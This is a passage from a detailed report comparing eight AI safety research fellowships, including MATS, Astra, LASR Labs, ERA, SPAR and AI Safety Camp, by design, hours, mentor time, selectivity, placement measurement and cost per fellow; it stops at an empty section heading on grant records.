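# AI safety research fellowships compared: design, cost, selectivity and outcomes from MATS to remote programmes

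## The eight programmes and the terms used to compare them

An AI safety research fellowship is a fixed period, usually two to five months, in which someone fairly new to the field works on a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and governance work on laws, standards and company policy. In this report, a fellow is anyone a programme admits, including those it calls scholars, mentees or participants, and a mentor is the researcher who sets or supervises the fellow's project. Most full-time programmes also pay fellows a stipend for living costs.

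Funders pay for these programmes because they believe too few people can do AI safety research. MATS, the best known of them, describes its purpose in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) as clearing a talent bottleneck. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first funded MATS in November 2021. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* says the grant pays for talks, workshops, mentorship and connections with researchers in Berkeley. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists a later grant, for the PIBBSS fellowship, under "capacity building", meaning that the funder is paying more for future researchers than for any particular finding. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 such programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), estimates that they have cost at least $70 million so far. Some doubt that junior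 researchers are what the field lacks. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026, and Thomas-Walters concludes from the same review that senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers are scarcer.

### Who runs the programmes, and for whom

MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, and a nonprofit called MATS Research now runs it in Berkeley and London. The letters once stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. They now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The first full-scale round had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. For summer 2026 MATS planned on 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which lowers the number of fellows per mentor from more than four to just over one. It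 began moving to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. Any adult may apply, with or without experience in AI safety. Each fellow joins a stream, the group working under one mentor or team of mentors, and mentors choose their own fellows. Some fellows then get an extension, a funded period to continue their project after the main programme.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses many AI safety organisations, runs the Astra Fellowship. The first cohort arrived in January 2024. Fellows work in Berkeley, though Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* also offers people already in the UK a desk in London. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* is for people who want to move into a full-time safety job or start an organisation of their own, and it requires no earlier work in the field. The half of the programme devoted to strategy is more demanding: applicants there need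 a strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI, as Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* makes plain. (A "stream" at Astra is a broad research area, which MATS would call a track.)

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) is a project of the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Fellows work in teams of three or four, and each team writes one paper. The programme suits people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year or so. Its fellows have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google.

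ERA, in Cambridge, was running by 2022. It has supported more than 200 fellows, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. The university's data-science centre, C2D3, advertised the summer 2026 round to both researchers and entrepreneurs (*ERA*, 2026). Governance is a large part of the programme. Of the 24 people in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), seven worked on technical safety, eight on technical governance (for instance, how to detect a forbidden training run) and nine on AI governance. The fellows included a former criminal prosecutor and a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office.

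SPAR and AI Safety Camp are the two programmes that people can do from home, alongside a job or a degree. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and is now run by the field-building organisation Kairos. It accepts people from undergraduates to working professionals and does not require research experience. AI Safety Camp, which Thomas-Walters dates to 2018, is the oldest of the eight. A small group of organisers had run eleven editions by early 2026. They look for newcomers outside the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and from fields such as law and hardware design, and place them in teams with a more experienced project lead.

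The PIBBSS Fellowship, which has run since 2022, recruits doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and economics to apply their discipline's tools to a question in AI safety. The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the initials of the old name, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. It has just over 73 alumni, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026). The summer 2026 cohort met in London, and the current cohort, in Cape Town, is the first in the southern hemisphere.

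ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course and only loosely a fellowship. Callum McDougall founded it. Participants work in London through a fixed curriculum in machine learning, with only a short project at the end. According to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), the organisers select for technical aptitude, especially in Python programming, and for the likelihood that a person will go into safety rather than general AI development. They do not regard it as a true entry-level programme. Eight of the 26 people who finished the 2026 summer round had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

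| Programme | Format | Length | Hours a week | Latest cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | In person, Berkeley and London | 10 to 12 weeks (2026) | 40 | 120 (summer 2026) |
| Astra | In person, Berkeley, with a London hub | 5 months (from September 2026) | Full-time | About 20 planned (January 2024) |
| LASR Labs | In person, London, in teams | 13 weeks (January to April 2027) | Full-time | 12 to 16 (2026) |
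| ERA | In person, Cambridge | 10 weeks (July to September 2026) | Full-time | 24 (summer 2026) |
| SPAR | Remote | 3 months (February to May 2026) | 5 to 20 | More than 130 projects (spring 2026) |
| AI Safety Camp | Remote, in teams | About 3 months (early 2026) | Part-time | — |
| PIBBSS Fellowship | In person, Cape Town | About 3 months (November 2026 to February 2027) | Full-time | About 20 (winter 2026–27) |
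| ARENA | In person, London, taught | 5 weeks, the first optional (May to June 2026) | Full-time | 27 started, 26 finished (summer 2026) |

SPAR's cohort size is a count of projects, and a project can have more than one fellow, so its cohort is probably the largest of all. Thomas-Walters gives MATS 60 fellows, half the number MATS announced for summer 2026; the table uses MATS's figure. MATS cohorts also vary in length. The one that finished on 4 December lasted 10 weeks, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and the winter 2027 one will last 12.

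### Measures of cost, selectivity and outcome

A programme's cost per fellow can differ several-fold depending on how it is calculated. Marginal cost is what the programme spends to take one more fellow. Fully loaded cost is its total spending, including staff, office and overheads, divided by the number of fellows. For example, a hypothetical programme with 30 fellows might spend $600,000 on staff and premises, plus $10,000 per fellow on stipends and housing. Its marginal cost is $10,000, at least until it has to hire someone or rent more space, and its fully loaded cost is $30,000. Marginal cost is the relevant figure for a donor considering whether to fund a bigger cohort, while fully loaded cost helps a donor judge whether the programme should exist at all. Comparing one programme's marginal cost with another's fully loaded cost is misleading. MATS does not pay its mentors, so neither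 measure includes their hours, which may be its scarcest resource.

The acceptance rate is offers or places divided by applicants. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* gives 571 applications, 30 offers and 27 people who started, which makes 5.3% by offers and 4.7% by places. These two rates differ little, but the number of applicants is a less reliable basis for comparison, because it depends on how widely a programme advertises and how long its form takes to fill in, and because the same person may apply to several programmes in a year. Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which does not mean that so few were good enough or that the rest were rejected everywhere.

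The placement rate is the share of former fellows who work in AI safety at a stated time. MATS currently reports a rate of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. The time matters because such a figure combines people who finished a year ago with people who finished in 2022, and the two groups have had very different amounts of time to find a job or leave the field. If the figure comes from a survey, readers also need the response rate, the share of recipients who answered, because fellows who found work in AI safety may be more likely to reply.

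Placement rates also can't be added up across programmes, because some people attend more than one. Chris Clay tracked the careers of more than 600 former fellows of nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go* and found that 21.5% had done more than one. ERA's summer 2026 cohort included a researcher who had already completed both LASR and MATS, so all three programmes could count him if he takes a safety job.

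Funders care most about what a programme changed. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, or the same jobs, if the programme had not existed. A selection effect is a good outcome that comes from whom a programme admitted rather than what it did for them.

If the invented programme admitted only people who were already certain to enter the field, all 30 fellows would be working in AI safety a year later. The programme could truthfully report 100% placement, but it would have added no researchers. If it instead admitted 30 people who were unlikely to enter the field, and six did so only because of the programme, placement would fall to 20% but the field would gain six researchers. The cost per added researcher is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows who became researchers because of the programme. In the second case, that is $30,000 divided by 0.2,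 or $150,000. In the first case, it is undefined because the share is zero.

No real programme matches either case exactly, but the first is realistic. When ARENA's summer 2026 round ended, six of its 26 fellows had a confirmed full-time job in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. ARENA discloses this in *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*. Less scrupulous organisers would have counted the six as placements.

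Selection also confounds comparisons between programme designs. PIBBSS takes people who have or are working towards doctorates, while SPAR takes undergraduates who have never done research. If a larger share of PIBBSS fellows became researchers, that alone would be very weak evidence that full-time work in one place is better than part-time work online, because most of them were already researchers when they arrived.

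The counterfactual for a placement depends on the job as well as the person. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have filled the post with someone equally good. If an organisation has one opening and two strong candidates, a fellowship that tips the choice towards one of them may change that person's career completely without changing the number of people working on AI safety.

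Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, partly answered this in a reply to Thomas-Walters. He wrote that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they are hired. If all 30 of the certain entrants would otherwise have arrived a year later, the programme has given the field up to 30 extra years of work, which a placement rate measured five years on would not show. But a high placement rate doesn't show that MATS speeds up entry, which would take evidence such as how long fellows take to reach a first job compared with similar people who did not attend.

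### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these programmes varies considerably in how well it can show that a programme changed anyone's career. The main types, roughly from weakest to strongest, are the programmes' own descriptions and budgets; admissions records; surveys that fellows fill in at the start and the end; surveys of former fellows; career tracking from public profiles, as in Clay's study; and comparisons with similar people who did not take part, ideally where a lottery decided who got in. Cost-effectiveness models have no fixed place in this ranking because their reliability depends on their inputs. A comparison need not be expensive, because any programme that rejects applicants could look up what became of those it almost accepted. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes in the audit, which include all eight of these, had published such a comparison.

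## Programme documents: how each design uses the time of fellows and mentors

A programme's description of itself is the best source on its design, such as who picks the research question and how much of a mentor's time a fellow gets, but it is poor evidence of results. The seven research programmes differ a good deal in when a fellow gets a project. SPAR and AI Safety Camp have projects ready before any fellow applies. PIBBSS settles the project during its interviews and ERA does so after making offers, while many MATS, Astra and LASR fellows choose in the first week or two of the programme. Choosing well takes time, and spending 40 hours on it is practical for a fellow who will work 480 hours but not for one who will work 65.

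### Full-time programmes with individual projects

MATS mentors rank the applicants to their stream, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers. Each applicant gets at most one offer, even if several mentors want them. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, which seems apt because the mentor's research agenda largely determines the fellow's work.

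MATS streams vary in how much say fellows have over their projects. For summer 2026, MATS listed a cybersecurity stream whose mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. The mentor of a stream on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, proposes several projects but will also listen to the fellow's own ideas. In agent foundations, a mix of philosophy and mathematics about when people can justifiably trust an AI system, mentor and fellow aim to agree on a topic by the second week. In the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences, and from week two each fellow works under the researcher who pitched their assigned project.

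In a normal week, a fellow spends 40 hours on research, including at least one with the mentor, who also answers messages between meetings. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, often have two or three hours with their mentor. They also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. One biosecurity mentor in the MATS autumn cohort planned only two half-hour meetings a week, on Mondays and Thursdays, and warned applicants not to expect help with debugging code.

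Research managers at MATS meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress and help when a project stalls. They may also coach fellows on productivity, careers or where to publish, according to the guide for summer applicants (MATS, 2026). In the same guide, MATS advises people who want a structured curriculum or tightly defined tasks to think again before applying.

MATS fellows write a research plan around the middle of the programme and present a poster at a symposium at the end. The programme does not require a paper, and 12 weeks is a short time to find a question, answer it and publish. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, according to MATS's retrospective on that cohort.

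The extension gives fellows time to finish their work. It lasts six to 12 months and usually begins about two weeks after the main programme. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers then assess their plan and poster double-blind. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and about 75% of all fellows continue. If three-quarters of fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the average across all fellows is 12 weeks in the main programme and 19.5 in the extension, so the extension makes up 62% of the total time. MATS estimates about 60%.

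Many papers by MATS fellows took most of a year, which matters when reading a list of them. According to MATS, 75% of fellows in the spring 2024 extension published results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers, and conferences accepted 57% of those.

Astra keeps every fellow for five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, with no separate extension. In the half devoted to experiments on AI models, the host organisation pitches projects, and fellow and mentor choose one together. Constellation says each fellow meets weekly with the mentor and, separately, with a research manager. In the strategy and governance half, most fellows work on their mentor's priorities. Constellation expects a small number to pursue their own question, with help from its staff instead of a mentor. It considers people for this route if they already have several years of full-time work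 in the field.

Constellation emphasises what fellows do next more than a final paper. Its placement team helps fellows find full-time jobs, and fellows who start an organisation get help with hiring, fundraising and operations. The outcome it highlights most came from the first cohort, in which Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over a few years. This example shows that the format can produce such work, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

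For some people Astra is a second fellowship. Constellation lists recent MATS alumni among the applicants it wants for the strategy half, and gives ERA as an example of the earlier experience it looks for in people changing careers. It explains that the organisations it hosts often find even graduates of established programmes short of strategic judgement and initiative. This may well be true, but Constellation gave no figures and was advertising Astra as a solution to the problem.

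According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, staff make offers first, then help the new fellows develop project ideas and match them with mentors. Fellows can therefore bring questions that no mentor had advertised, which suits a programme that admits former prosecutors and policy advisers alongside engineers. But they accept their places without knowing who will supervise them.

Each ERA fellow has a desk in the Cambridge office and spends ten weeks on one substantial project, technical or political, with a research manager's help. ERA typically holds more than 30 events in that time, or about three a week, so attending all of them would take up a noticeable part of the working week. Top fellows can stay on as Research Scholars for six months or more of full-time, funded research. This is probably rarer than at MATS, where three in four continue, since ERA describes the extension as being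 for "top" fellows.

PIBBSS has a harder matching problem because its fellows are experts in fields other than AI safety. An evolutionary biologist may have useful tools but not know which AI safety question they fit. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* describes several rounds of interviews in which applicants discuss their research interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor before the final decision. The organisers made those decisions by mid-September for a November start. This process takes a lot of staff and mentor time, including time spent on applicants who may not get in, but those accepted arrive with a project they can start immediately.

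PrincInt, the parent organisation of PIBBSS, pairs each fellow with a mentor who works on AI safety. Because the mentor knows the problem and the fellow knows the method, supervision is probably more two-way than at MATS. Fellows share an office that hosts regular talks, go on a retreat of several days at the start and another at the end, and present their work at a symposium.

### A team paper at LASR, and a course at ARENA

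Fellows at LASR Labs work in teams rather than on individual projects. In the first week, called week 0, they study and criticise a handful of proposals. They then state their preferences, and the staff sort them into teams. According to LASR Labs, each team has 12 weeks to write its paper with a supervisor and submit it. The organisers spend a whole week on the choice of project because they think two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter.

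Working in teams lets LASR fellows put more labour into each paper. A team of three working full-time for 12 weeks puts in 1,440 hours, and a team of four puts in 1,920. Even the smaller team spends nearly as many hours on its paper as a MATS fellow works in the main programme and a six-month extension combined, and the team finishes by April.

Every LASR fellow should also leave with a paper to show an employer. This requirement is modest, since a preprint counts and does not need peer review. Conference acceptances are better evidence of quality. LASR teams had three papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the organisers picked one of them for a talk. However, readers cannot easily tell who did what on a paper with four junior authors. LASR advertises no extension, though many alumni have continued working with their supervisors.

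For most of the ARENA course, participants all work through the same exercises with help from the teaching staff, so they do not need to find a research question. The course runs for five weeks at 40 hours a week, which is 200 hours in total, or 160 for those who skip the optional first week.

### Part-time programmes that run online

SPAR recruits mentors first. Each mentor proposes a three-month project, and staff decide which to accept. In the spring 2026 round, fellows could apply from 17 December and started work on 16 February, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. They applied to specific projects and could apply to several.

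From then on, the mentor decides nearly everything. SPAR tells prospective mentors that they can write their own application questions, take as many fellows as they like or turn everyone down. Its staff advertise the projects, do the administration and require regular written reports from the fellows. Reports matter more in a remote programme, where a fellow who is stuck can stop communicating for two weeks without anyone noticing.

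SPAR fellows work 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR says many successful fellows had never done research before. The round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where fellows present posters and short talks to people from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. SPAR expected more than 90 projects at the December 2025 Demo Day. It says that most projects lead to a paper or preprint, and that many fellows and mentors keep working together afterwards by private arrangement.

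SPAR has so far relied largely on volunteers, and an earlier version of its website described it as a volunteer programme. In *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement, its parent organisation Kairos listed stipends and closer research management among the changes it was considering. Both would make SPAR more like the full-time programmes, but would also increase its costs.

AI Safety Camp also collects its projects in advance, but the people who lead them are participants too. Leads of research projects need some research experience, and one year of a PhD or an earlier fellowship such as MATS or PIBBSS is enough. The organisers comment on each proposal, give everyone who applies on time at least one call, and judge only the revised version. Accepted leads pick their own teams.

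AI Safety Camp asks everyone in a team to work 10 hours a week and attend a weekly meeting, and leads must do at least as much. Its eleventh edition had 27 public projects. It is the only one of the seven research programmes that openly invites projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development. Leads of such projects need experience of that kind of work, such as organising tech workers, and a research record would not help them much.

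At the end of AI Safety Camp, teams present their results at an online conference. Their output varies more than at the other programmes. The camp's summary of its tenth edition lists papers, resources for the community, grants for further research and team members' moves into full-time safety work. The organisers describe the camp as part incubator, meaning that they expect some projects to fail and a few to outgrow the programme. Projects that began there have raised $1.4 million in grants, according to a fundraising appeal by the camp. One example is AI Standards Lab, which contributes to the technical standards behind European AI law. Its founder, Ariel Gil, guesses that without the camp a full-time job in the field would have come at least a year later. This testimonial comes from an appeal for money, so it deserves somewhat less weight, but former fellows rarely estimate in years what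 difference a programme made.

### Total hours per fellow

These formats are easier to compare in hours. MATS is the only full-time programme here that specifies a 40-hour week, so the hours for the other full-time programmes are estimates based on the same week.

| Programme | Weeks × hours a week | Hours per fellow | Stated mentor time | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 × 40 | 480 | At least 1 hour a week | Extension of 6 to 12 months |
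| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 × 40 | 400 | At least 1 hour a week | Extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Astra | 21.7 × 40 | About 870 | Weekly meeting | Help with jobs and start-ups |
| LASR Labs | 13 × 40 | 520 | — | Informal work with supervisor |
| ERA | 10 × 40 | 400 | — | Six months or more for top fellows |
| PIBBSS | About 13 × 40 | About 520 | — | — |
| SPAR | 13 × 5 to 13 × 20 | 65 to 260 | 2 to 10 hours a week per mentor | Informal work with mentor |
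| AI Safety Camp | 15 × 10 | 150 | Lead works at least 10 hours a week | Outside grants for some projects |
| ARENA | 5 × 40 | 200 | — | — |

The figure for AI Safety Camp uses the dates 10 January to 27 April 2026, from a third-party events listing, Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. The camp advertised three months, which would make 130 hours. Astra's five months are about 21.7 weeks.

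The extension affects a MATS fellow's total hours more than any of these details. Six months at 40 hours a week add 1,040 hours, so a fellow who stays on works 1,520 hours in total, about ten times as many as someone at AI Safety Camp. A 12-month extension adds 2,080 hours, for a total of 2,560. Anyone who compares what these people have achieved two years later is comparing a small part-time project with most of a year's full-time research, or more.

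SPAR and MATS may use similar amounts of fellows' time in total, though SPAR divides it among more than three times as many people. Kairos says SPAR has more than 400 fellows a round. If they average 10 hours a week, which is a guess from the lower half of the range, they work 52,000 hours between them. The 120 fellows at MATS in summer 2026 would have worked 57,600 hours in the main programme.

An hour of part-time work is probably worth less to the project than an hour of full-time work. Someone who works for two hours on a weekday evening has to spend part of them remembering where they left off. Fixed commitments also take a larger share of part-time hours. A one-hour weekly meeting takes a tenth of the working week at AI Safety Camp and a fortieth at MATS. But part-time fellows lose nothing while waiting for a long experiment to run or an expert to reply, because these take calendar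 time and little labour.

Comparisons between years are getting harder too. LASR now teaches fellows to automate parts of their research with AI, so a fellow in 2027 may get much more done in 520 hours than one in 2023 did.

The programmes also differ in what fellows can do with their hours. A SPAR fellow who works 65 hours, the bottom of the range, can find out whether they enjoy research and perhaps contribute an experiment to someone else's paper. That is a reasonable use of a week and a half of work, spread over three months, for an undergraduate who might otherwise commit to a doctorate without having tried research. Few people could develop a research agenda in that time. MATS and Astra fellows have time to recover from a false start, which could use up an entire SPAR project.

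### How much mentor time a fellow gets

At MATS, the minimum of one hour of mentor meetings a week comes to 12 hours for 480 hours of a fellow's work, or one hour for every 40. SPAR has about three fellows for every mentor. If each fellow works 10 hours a week, a mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week provides one hour for every 15 hours of fellows' work, and a mentor who gives 10 hours provides one for every three.

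These numbers are not fully comparable, because SPAR's cover all supervision, while the weekly hour at MATS is for meetings and leaves out messages, comments on drafts and the time mentors spend choosing fellows. Some MATS mentors also hold that hour as a group meeting, which takes less of their time per fellow. Still, remote fellows may well get more supervision per hour of work than fellows who share an office do.

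That could count in favour of the full-time design. If mentors' time is the scarce resource, each hour of it should support as much research as possible, and a full-time fellow can do a week's work after one conversation with a mentor. This is possible partly because fellows in full-time programmes can also get help from other people. In MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, the median fellow estimated that research managers had saved them 10 productive hours over the programme, and the median mentor estimated a saving of four. Both figures are guesses by the people involved, but four hours is a third of the minimum time a mentor must give one fellow.

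AI Safety Camp instead saves senior researchers' time by barely involving them. A lead who works 10 hours a week alongside perhaps three other people is more available than MATS requires any mentor to be. But the lead might be a second-year doctoral student, and spends much of that time doing the project rather than advising. This may be better than an hour with an expert for help with a bug or a confusing result, but it is a poor substitute when the team has picked a question that a more experienced researcher would have recognised as a dead end.

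People who run these programmes often say that mentors are scarcer than fellows. In the same retrospective, MATS calls mentor time its limiting constraint and reports that 95% of mentors would have had to give up progress on their own projects to take one more fellow. MATS mentors are unpaid, and in return they mainly get help with their research and practice at supervising. The exchange makes sense for them if 480 hours of a fellow's work advance their research more than the hours they give up would have, which is likely with a strong fellow but doubtful with a weak one. This is why MATS lets mentors choose their fellows and would rather reject a good applicant than admit a poor one.

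The retrospective also contains evidence against the claim that mentors are the binding constraint. MATS was short of money that winter and could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so its executives rationed places among the mentors. The executives also thought that the applicants who just missed out were generally quite talented. A donor could therefore have paid for more places that winter without MATS finding new mentors, however much time each fellow took from a mentor.

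The supply of mentors has grown since then. MATS planned to have 100 mentors in summer 2026 and SPAR had more than 130 that spring, though some people may have mentored at both. ERA writes in an announcement for its winter 2027 programme that only a handful of mentors and organisations work on reducing the risks from frontier AI, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers unless ERA means only very senior people.

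It probably does, and the disagreement may be about what counts as a mentor. SPAR typically accepts mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so someone can be a fellow one year and a mentor the next. This quickly gives the field more mentors, but not more people with 10 years of experience, the group Thomas-Walters found to be in short supply.

Applications are also spread unevenly across projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 one project received 249 applications and another received five. It adds that well-known mentors and prestigious employers usually attract more applications, and that mentors often have more strong applicants than places. So the mentors in demand are scarce, while others struggle to find a fellow with the right skills. Recruiting another 50 mentors at random would therefore help less than the overall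 ratio of applicants to mentors suggests.

### Who can take part, and what a shared office adds

Many people who could do the work cannot join a full-time programme in another city. Somebody with a job has to resign or persuade an employer to grant three months' leave, with no promise of a post in the field afterwards. A stipend covers the rent but does not protect the old job. Parents of young children and people who look after a relative may be unable to move, even when the programme provides a room.

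MATS makes some exceptions to its full-time, in-person format. It lets a few exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week. It also allows remote participation case by case if the mentor agrees, and describes this as an option for exceptional candidates. In winter 2023–24, five of the 63 fellows were fully remote. These exceptions help people whom a mentor already wants very much, but they are little use to borderline applicants, who may also decide not to apply after reading the standard requirements.

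An applicant's nationality can also determine which in-person programmes are realistic, because visa support varies. About half of MATS fellows are international, and MATS arranges J-1 visas, the American category for exchange visitors. J-1 holders cannot take part part-time from within the United States. People who can't get an American visa can work from MATS's London office instead, but MATS does not sponsor British visas. LASR offers visa support through a scheme called Government Authorised Exchange, and ERA also offers visa support. Astra accepts foreign students at American universities under some conditions, including their university's approval. PIBBSS offers letters in support of a short-term visa for its Cape Town cohort.

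SPAR and AI Safety Camp avoid nearly all of this, since a fellow needs only a computer and some free evenings. But unpaid programmes also exclude people, because ten hours a week for 15 weeks is a lot to ask of someone who already works long hours to get by. AI Safety Camp's organisers say stipends would let young researchers concentrate on their project without taking side jobs, but they had no money for stipends when they recruited leads for the 2026 edition.

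Defenders of the in-person format reply that remote fellows miss the contacts people make in a shared office. Constellation, which argues this most directly, expects five months among the organisations in its building to do more for a fellow's career than the same work done elsewhere, and it counts more than 300 visits a week from experts in the field. The argument is plausible because people in a small field hear about jobs and unpublished results over lunch, and an employer who has watched someone work for three months needs a reference less.

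There is little evidence on whether fellows make more connections in person than remotely. The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 made five professional connections and met five potential future collaborators, but there is no matching figure for remote fellows. Most of the 12 testimonials that ERA publishes mention other fellows, speakers or experts whom the writer met through the programme, and one fellow from 2023 thinks it highly likely that they would not have their current job without it. ERA chose which testimonials to publish, so they may not be representative. SPAR, which is remote, tries to provide some of the same contact through online coffee chats, occasional meetups in person and Demo Day, and one of its fellows praises a mentor who was generous with introductions.

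Whether a remote fellow loses these contacts depends on what they would have done otherwise. A recent graduate who could have gone to Berkeley but chose SPAR has given up some of them. For a software engineer who has children, lives in a city with no AI safety organisations and could never have gone, the useful comparison is with no fellowship at all, and SPAR provides a mentor and a few colleagues they would not otherwise have met.

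SPAR could easily measure the difference for everyone else by asking its fellows the two questions that MATS asked in 2024, about new connections and likely collaborators. If the median answer were four, the case for flying people to Berkeley would have to rest on something other than the contacts they make there. A median of one would give remote programmes good reason to spend their next grant on a week together in person.

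## Budgets and stipends: what a participant costs

Only MATS and AI Safety Camp have published a cost per participant, and they calculated it differently. Astra, LASR Labs and PIBBSS advertise their stipends, which give a minimum cost per fellow because they exclude staff and premises. For ERA and ARENA, the best evidence is funders' grant records, which give a total but not the number of fellows. Kairos has described SPAR's costs but given no figures.

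| Programme | Public figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $40,800 per additional fellow (2026) | Marginal cost, probably without the extension |
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 per participant | Yearly budget divided by participants |
| Astra | $42,000 per fellow, plus up to $75,000 of compute | Floor for the stipend, approximate maximum for compute |
| LASR Labs | £15,000 per fellow (January 2027) | Floor (stipend) |
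| PIBBSS | About $9,000 per fellow (winter 2026–27) | Floor (stipend) |
| ERA | £1,876,458 in total (2025) | Grant for two programmes and a conference |
| ARENA | £845,790 in total (January 2025) | Grant for an unstated number of cohorts |
| SPAR | — | — |

### Published costs

When raising money for 2026, Kidd told donors that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800, up from the $35,000 per fellow Kidd had requested for summer 2025. The increase may only reflect a longer programme. If the summer 2025 round lasted ten weeks, like the winter round before it, the weekly cost per fellow was $3,500, compared with $3,400 over the 12 weeks of summer 2026.

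Kidd did not itemise the $40,800, but the advertised benefits account for most of it. According to MATS, fellows in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power to run experiments on AI models. That leaves $13,800 for 12 weeks of housing, meals and travel and for any extra staff time. This is too little to also fund the six- to 12-month research extension, so the $40,800 almost certainly excludes it.

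That figure is probably also too low for the next cohort. For winter 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus compute of up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks and $16,000 on technical ones. Over 12 weeks, a technical fellow who used the whole compute budget would cost about $62,000 in stipend and compute, and a non-technical fellow almost $40,000. Many fellows will use less compute, but these totals exclude housing and meals.

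AI Safety Camp's organisers estimated a cost of $600 to $3,000 per participant around the time of the ninth edition, by dividing a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by roughly 100 participants. This is close to a fully loaded cost. At the low end, a $58,000 version of the camp would have paid two organisers for four months, with no stipends and no continuous support for teams once their projects had started. The top of the range is probably too high, because the organisers' $313,000 budget assumed 160 participants, or about $2,000 each.

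AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition, meaning organisers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. With 100 participants, that would be $1,260 each.

AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal for its eleventh edition allows a fairer comparison with MATS, because it shows what extra money would have bought. The camp offered to run 25 projects for $40,000, or 35 for $70,000, which would also pay a third organiser. It expected 40 projects to involve at least 150 people, or nearly four per project. The additional $30,000 would therefore have added places for about 37 people, at roughly $800 each. At the margin, a MATS fellow costs about 51 times as much as a camp participant.

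SPAR is probably one of the cheaper programmes per participant. Kairos (2026) says it designed SPAR to have a low marginal cost per participant, and expects to accept well over 500 fellows in the current round. But it now wants to stop minimising costs such as compute, and to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors. Hiring them need not make SPAR expensive. Kairos advertises generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000 a year outside the most expensive cities. If research managers earn the same and SPAR has 1,000 fellows a year, each manager's salary would add $105 to $145 per fellow. Compute could add much more, since even $1,000 per fellow would cost as much as seven to ten managers' salaries.

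### What stipends and compute budgets imply

Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. The stipend alone is slightly more than MATS's marginal cost. Fellows doing experiments also get a compute budget of about $15,000 a month, or $75,000 over the programme. Stipend and compute together would come to $117,000, but only the stipend is a minimum cost, since a fellow may not spend the whole compute budget. These figures exclude the desk in Berkeley, shared meals, research managers and placement team that Constellation also provides.

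These compute budgets pay for research as well as training. A donor who gives Astra $75,000 for a fellow's experiments is partly paying for the results, and might have paid a similar amount if the fellow had worked at a research organisation. The compute budget makes Astra look expensive next to AI Safety Camp, where a team of about four shares at most $1,000. With that smaller budget, the camp's teams cannot attempt many of the experiments that an Astra fellow can.

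LASR Labs has raised its stipend by more than a third. Fellows who started in July 2026 received £11,000 for 13 weeks, according to Nawab's *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (2026). Those who start in January 2027 will receive £15,000. LASR Labs also provides food, office space and flights. Each team writes one paper, so stipends now total £45,000 per paper for a team of three and £60,000 for a team of four.

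The PIBBSS stipend is much lower, at $3,000 a month, or about $9,000 for the winter programme. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* also promises accommodation, lunch and dinner on workdays, and a return flight to Cape Town. Comparing stipends alone would understate what PIBBSS provides, since LASR fellows have to find their own housing in London.

### What grant records add

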